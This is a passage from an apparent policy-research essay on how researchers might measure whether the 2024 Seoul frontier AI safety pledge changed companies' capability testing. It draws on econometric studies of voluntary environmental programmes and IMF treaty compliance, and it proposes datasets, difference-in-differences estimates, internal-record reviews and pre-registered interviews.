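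Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, modelled which American chemical firms joined and used the result to correct their estimate of the programme's effect. They still found that participants released significantly less. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) studied a wider set of industries. According to Bi and Khanna, the effect in that study disappeared once the analysis allowed for cuts made before the programme and for year-to-year changes that affected all firms. Other researchers made similar allowances for time and still found an effect.

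Later work compared individual plants instead of companies, because the EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, and compared the plants that had made their own commitments with those that had not. Since every company in the sample had joined, this removes the difference between willing and unwilling companies. The plants that committed cut their releases no more than the others did. However, if signing led a company to clean up all its plants equally, this design would miss the effect.

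Bi and Khanna also used data on plants, but they included plants whose owners never joined. They found that releases fell at an annual rate 35% higher at participating plants, and that the effect went beyond the two ozone chemicals. Only the plants that joined in the first year made significantly larger cuts. The two studies reached opposite conclusions from much the same data, partly because they chose different comparison groups.

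### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes of practice, but nobody outside checked whether members followed them, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, were dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly.

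Companies already inclined to test may sign a pledge, in which case a simple comparison of signers with non-signers overstates its effect. This is the kind of selection that has mattered so far for Seoul. Companies may also sign to deflect criticism, and the comparison then understates the effect.

After Responsible Care began, non-members sped up their improvement while members carried on at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to the firms outside it. If so, it did some good, but comparing members with non-members would make it look useless or harmful. The Seoul pledge could have had the same effect on Apple or DeepSeek if it led journalists to ask why those companies had no safety framework.

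### Treaties that attract the willing

The debate most relevant to the Seoul pledge is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that the treaty mostly attracted countries that had already changed. She used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and lined them up by the number of years before or after each one signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, which fits her view. She then built a statistical model to allow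 for unseen willingness, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the treaty itself had little power to constrain.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, since a government may start complying before it signs because it is about to sign. Google DeepMind may likewise have published its framework four days before the Seoul summit because of the coming pledge. Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's estimate at about 13 points and argued that most of the drop from 27 came from other choices in her model, such as how she handled time. When they removed just her correction for selection, the estimate rose only to about 16.

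They preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. To capture willingness, they added observable signs of it, including whether a country had opened up to foreign capital and whether it had joined the main world trade agreement. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings. They estimated that signing made a country about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments the following year, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points.

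More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the question with fewer assumptions in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*. They found that both sides were partly right, because the treaty attracted countries already willing to comply and also constrained them. The constraining effect was smaller than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted much longer.

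They also give a good example of how matching can fail. One study had used matching to test whether phone calls got Americans to vote. Two other researchers then used the same method to compare people on the calling list with people not on it, none of whom had been called. The true effect had to be zero, but the method gave a difference of 5.6 points.

### What carries over to AI

| Method | Where researchers used it | Version for Seoul | Main obstacle |
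|---|---|---|---|
| Count time from the date of signing | IMF treaty | Line up each company's tests by months before or after it signed | Sixteen companies signed on the same day |
| Separate what the law already required | 33/50 | Separate the models that the EU and state laws cover | Few frontier models fall outside them |
| Study smaller units | 33/50 | Study each model instead of each company | Misses effects on the whole company |
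| Measure willingness in advance | IMF treaty | Record White House promises and tests published before May 2024 | Much of it is invisible to outsiders |
| Try the method where the effect must be zero | Voter turnout | Count ordinary quality tests as well as capability tests | Reveals an error but doesn't correct it |

Counting time from the date of signing is the method least suited to the Seoul pledge. Countries accepted Article VIII in different years, so von Stein could distinguish changes that came as a country neared signing from changes that came with time. For the companies that signed at Seoul, the months after signing were also the months after the EU approved the AI Act, so the two effects are hard to separate. The four companies that joined in February 2025 add a little variation, but one of them, Magic, had already published its framework, much as the countries von Stein studied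 had already lifted their restrictions.

Another advantage of the 33/50 studies was that American law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined the program. Vidovic and Khanna chose these data because other research had found that companies reported selectively when disclosure was voluntary. Before 2026, no law required AI developers to publish capability tests. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge committed to transparency as well as assessments, so the pledge may have led them to report tests they were running anyway.

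The way the EPA recruited companies suggests another study. The agency invited companies in rounds, starting with the 600 or so largest polluters, so when a company joined depended partly on when it was invited. The British and South Korean governments presumably know which AI companies they approached before the summit and which ones declined. Companies that declined are a good guide to the effect of the pledge's text, while companies that were never asked are a better guide to what companies do when left alone. If the governments published the list, researchers could tell the two groups apart.

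### A dataset of model releases

The most straightforward study would record every significant model released since the beginning of 2023, by signatories and other developers. For each one, researchers would note:

- the release date and whether the model matched the best available at the time;
- every capability test reported, who ran it, when, and whether the safeguards were off;
- the number of ordinary quality benchmarks reported;
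- which pledges the developer had signed by then;
- which laws were in force, and which had passed but not yet taken effect.

Wang and colleagues offer a template in their thirty yes-or-no indicators. They also found that companies often retire old documents or bury them deep in their websites, so researchers would need archived copies.

The natural way to analyse the data is a difference-in-differences estimate. It compares the change among signatories with the change among developers that did not sign:

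effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

In this invented example, late adopters release 40 models in the period before the pledge and 40 between the pledge and 1 August 2025, the day before the EU's duties began. Developers that never signed release 20 in each period. The table shows how many models came with a published capability test, with the first period split in half.

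| | Before the pledge, first half | Before the pledge, second half | After the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late adopters | 3 of 20 (15%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Never signed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Gap | 5 points | 25 points | 30 points |

Over the whole first period, 25% of the late adopters' models and 10% of the others' models came with a test. The estimate is therefore (60 − 25) − (30 − 10), or 15 points. Comparing only the late adopters before and after the pledge would have given 35 points, and comparing the two groups after the pledge would have given 30.

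But the 15 points count as the pledge's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In this example, the gap between them grew by 20 points before anyone signed and by only 5 points afterwards, so most or all of the apparent effect could come from an older trend. The first estimates for 33/50 had essentially the same problem.

The comparison could also understate the pledge's effect. If the pledge put pressure on developers that never signed, and that pressure caused 10 of their 20 points of improvement, the real effect on signatories would be 25 points instead of 15.

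### What seventeen late adopters can show

A real study would have less data than the example suggests. Each company sets one policy for its models, so ten releases from Meta are closer to one observation than to ten. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 firms, while the Seoul pledge has seventeen late adopters and the comparison group used earlier had five developers.

The next table shows how many late adopters would have to start testing before the difference had less than a 5% probability of occurring if signing had no effect.

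| Non-signatories that start testing | Late adopters that would have to start |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9 of 17 |
| 1 of 5 | 13 of 17 |
| 2 of 5 | 16 of 17 |

The gap is more than 50 points in every row. If the pledge raised a company's chance of starting to test from 20% to 50%, which would be a big success for a voluntary agreement, the study would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the effect. Even that figure is too high, because Meta and Microsoft were already doing some testing before Seoul and so could not start.

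Matching signatories with similar non-signatories would shrink the sample further. Simmons and Hopkins had to drop about a third of their signings because those signings had no good match. Researchers who insisted on a non-signatory resembling Microsoft in size, market and earlier promises might be left with no pairs.

Only a huge effect would show up clearly in this dataset, so a finding of no effect would mean very little. The data would still be worth collecting because they could show whether the gap between signatories and others opened before May 2024, whether a given company had published tests for weapons or hacking before it signed, and whether companies began to publish more about everything. If signatories reported more mathematics and coding scores after Seoul as well as more dangerous-capability tests, the pledge would be a poor explanation for the increase, because it did not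 cover mathematics scores.

### Models outside the laws' reach

Bi and Khanna separated the two chemicals that companies had to give up anyway from the fifteen they could keep using. A study of the Seoul pledge could do the same by looking at models that the pledge covers but the EU and state laws do not. If a signatory tests such a model, the laws are a much less likely reason.

Suppose a company releases ten models and the laws cover six of them. If it tests only those six, it is probably testing because of the law. If it tests all ten, it has another reason for testing the other four, which could be the pledge, industry pressure or its own preference.

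But such models are rare, because nearly all frontier models come from large companies that use a lot of computing power and sell in Europe and America. The best candidates are unusually efficient models that perform as well as the leading ones but fall below the laws' compute thresholds. Researchers could also include slightly weaker models that a signatory's own framework covers, since some companies chose a wider scope than the pledge required.

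Microsoft would be a good company to study, because between 2025 and 2026 it rewrote its rule for choosing which models to test and based it on the laws. Researchers could list the models that fall outside the laws and ask Microsoft which ones it tested in each year. If it tested them in 2025 and stopped in 2026, that would suggest the framework it wrote for Seoul had its own effect until the laws replaced it.

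The law may lead a company to test models that it doesn't cover, because running an existing set of compliance tests on one more model may be cheap. That would complicate a comparison of models within a company. The comparison also has the same weakness as comparing plants within a company. If the pledge led Microsoft to test everything, comparing its models would not show the pledge's effect.

### Dated internal records

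Companies' internal files could answer questions that public data can't. The useful files on the Seoul pledge were written between late 2023 and August 2025, before anyone had a reason to defend the pledge's record.

- **Budgets** would show how much a company spent on capability tests each quarter and whether that changed after May 2024.
- **Hiring records** would show when it approved new posts for testers. Outsiders can partly reconstruct this from archived job adverts.
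- **Contracts with outside testers** would give the date when a company first paid for a test of weapons or cyber risks. The testers could publish the dates without revealing the results.
- **Board papers** would show the reasons that managers gave for the spending and any options they rejected.

A company's decisions are better evidence of the pledge's effect than the reasons its staff gave. A safety team that wants money will use whichever argument its managers find persuasive, and in the autumn of 2024 that might have been the Seoul pledge even if the team wanted the tests for other reasons. A budget that doubled after the pledge is stronger evidence, and a request that managers refused before the pledge and approved after it is stronger still.

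The difficulty is getting access. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks. In the fullest version, reviewers would have access to internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. The paper acknowledges that this could leak secrets and take up a lot of staff time, and suggests borrowing protections from other industries, such as secure reading rooms and logs of which files a reviewer opens.

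Anthropic and G42 have both promised to commission such reviews. G42's would be far more useful here, because G42 is a late adopter that never made the White House promise. Compliance reviewers normally check whether a company follows its framework, not why it has one. But a reviewer who already had the files could, with little extra work, also ask which of these tests the company had planned before May 2024. The auditors whom companies are hiring under the September 2026 Joint Commitment could ask Meta, Nvidia and xAI the same question.

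### Interviews with questions fixed in advance

Some of the evidence researchers need was never written down. A company may have dropped a test because of a conversation, or kept one because one senior employee insisted. The people who would know include safety leads, the managers who approved their budgets, policy staff who negotiated the pledge, former employees and outside testers.

Researchers should publish their questions before the first interview, together with the answers that would count for and against the pledge. Otherwise it would be easy to find support for any explanation in a long conversation. The order also matters. An interviewer who begins by asking about Seoul will hear a lot about Seoul. A better sequence would be:

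1. When did your company first test a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and what led to the decision?
2. On 20 May 2024, which tests had you planned for the following year?
3. Which of the tests you ran that year were not in the plan, and who asked for them?
4. Did anyone propose a test that the company refused?
5. What part, if any, did the Seoul pledge play?

Researchers should also ask the same questions, apart from the last, of people at companies that never signed, such as Apple. If they described similar decisions at similar times, the pledge would look less important.

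Staff may hold back in their answers. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a risk of compliance reviews, but they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Promising anonymity helps less when only four or five people at a company could have known the answer. Memory is also a problem because the decisions are now about two years old and everyone involved knows what happened next. Answers would be much more convincing if they matched a dated document.

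Interviews could also reveal whether the pledge affected some companies more than others, which an average would not show. King and Lenox cite a study of sixteen chemical plants which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. The Seoul pledge may similarly have given existing safety teams a stronger case for money, an effect that a count of companies that started testing would miss.

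### Following the September 2026 pledge

Nobody collected a proper baseline before Seoul. Researchers can still collect one for the Joint Commitment, because the signatories' first deadlines have not passed. They could record now what tests and audits each company carries out, name the outcomes they will measure, and check those outcomes again at fixed dates.

Amazon and Microsoft are the obvious comparison companies because they did not sign but face the same laws as the six that did. They are a much better comparison than any available for Seoul. If the signatories followed the six-month reporting deadline that Wang and colleagues suggest, they would have to explain by the end of March 2027 what they had changed.

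The comparison is already becoming harder to interpret because Microsoft has since signed both the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles. Amazon may be a better comparison, but a single company can differ from the rest for many reasons. The hacking incidents that led to the Joint Commitment will also have pushed every developer to test more.

The small number of companies limits this study too. If all six signatories hired outside auditors and neither Amazon nor Microsoft did, there would be a 1 in 28 chance of a split that clear even if signing made no difference. Any less clear split could easily be chance. The study might also change the behavior it measures, because people tend to do better when they expect an audit, as Homewood and colleagues note.

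Even clear evidence that the Joint Commitment worked would not show that the Seoul pledge did, because outside auditors make the Joint Commitment stronger. If the Joint Commitment changed nothing, though, it would be harder to believe that the weaker Seoul pledge had changed much.

### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the same records. The entries below describe a late adopter that now tests for dangerous capabilities.

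| Record | The pledge | The law | Industry pressure | Already inclined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First capability tests | Between May 2024 and the Paris summit | Close to August 2025, or as drafts of the Code appeared | Soon after joining the Forum or after a rival's tests | Before May 2024 |
| Models outside the laws | Tested if at the frontier | Mostly untested | Tested if rivals test theirs | Tested |
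| Budgets and hiring | Rise after May 2024 | Rise as legal duties approach | Rise after a request from customers or partners | No break in 2024 |
| Contracts with outside testers | New ones before the Paris summit | Terms that follow the Code | Same testers as other Forum members | Signed before Seoul |
| Board papers | Name the Seoul promise as the reason | Name fines or legal duties | Name rivals, customers or investors | Treat testing as routine |
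| Staff interviews | Recall tests added for Seoul | Recall lawyers asking for tests | Recall methods learned from other companies | Recall plans older than the pledge |
| Similar companies that did not sign | Test less, with the gap opening after May 2024 | Test as much if the same laws apply | Test as much if they face the same pressure | Test less, with the gap already there before May 2024 |

Several causes can affect one company, so its records would rarely fit a single column. Some rows also separate the explanations poorly. For example, the pledge and industry pressure both predict new tests in the second half of 2024 for a company that had just joined the Forum.

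The most useful single record would be the internal document in which a late adopter first approved money for a capability test it had not planned to run. It would be dated and would probably include the cost, the reason for the test, and the company's own estimate at the time of what would happen if managers refused. If the company wrote that it could wait for the EU's rules, the pledge brought the test forward, but if it expected to do the work under another budget, the pledge added little.

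Such a paper could still mislead if its author cited the pledge only because it was the argument most likely to persuade managers. Researchers could check for this by looking for an earlier version of the same request. If managers had refused it in March 2024 and approved it that September, with no new law, customer or Forum membership in between, the change would be hard to explain without the pledge.
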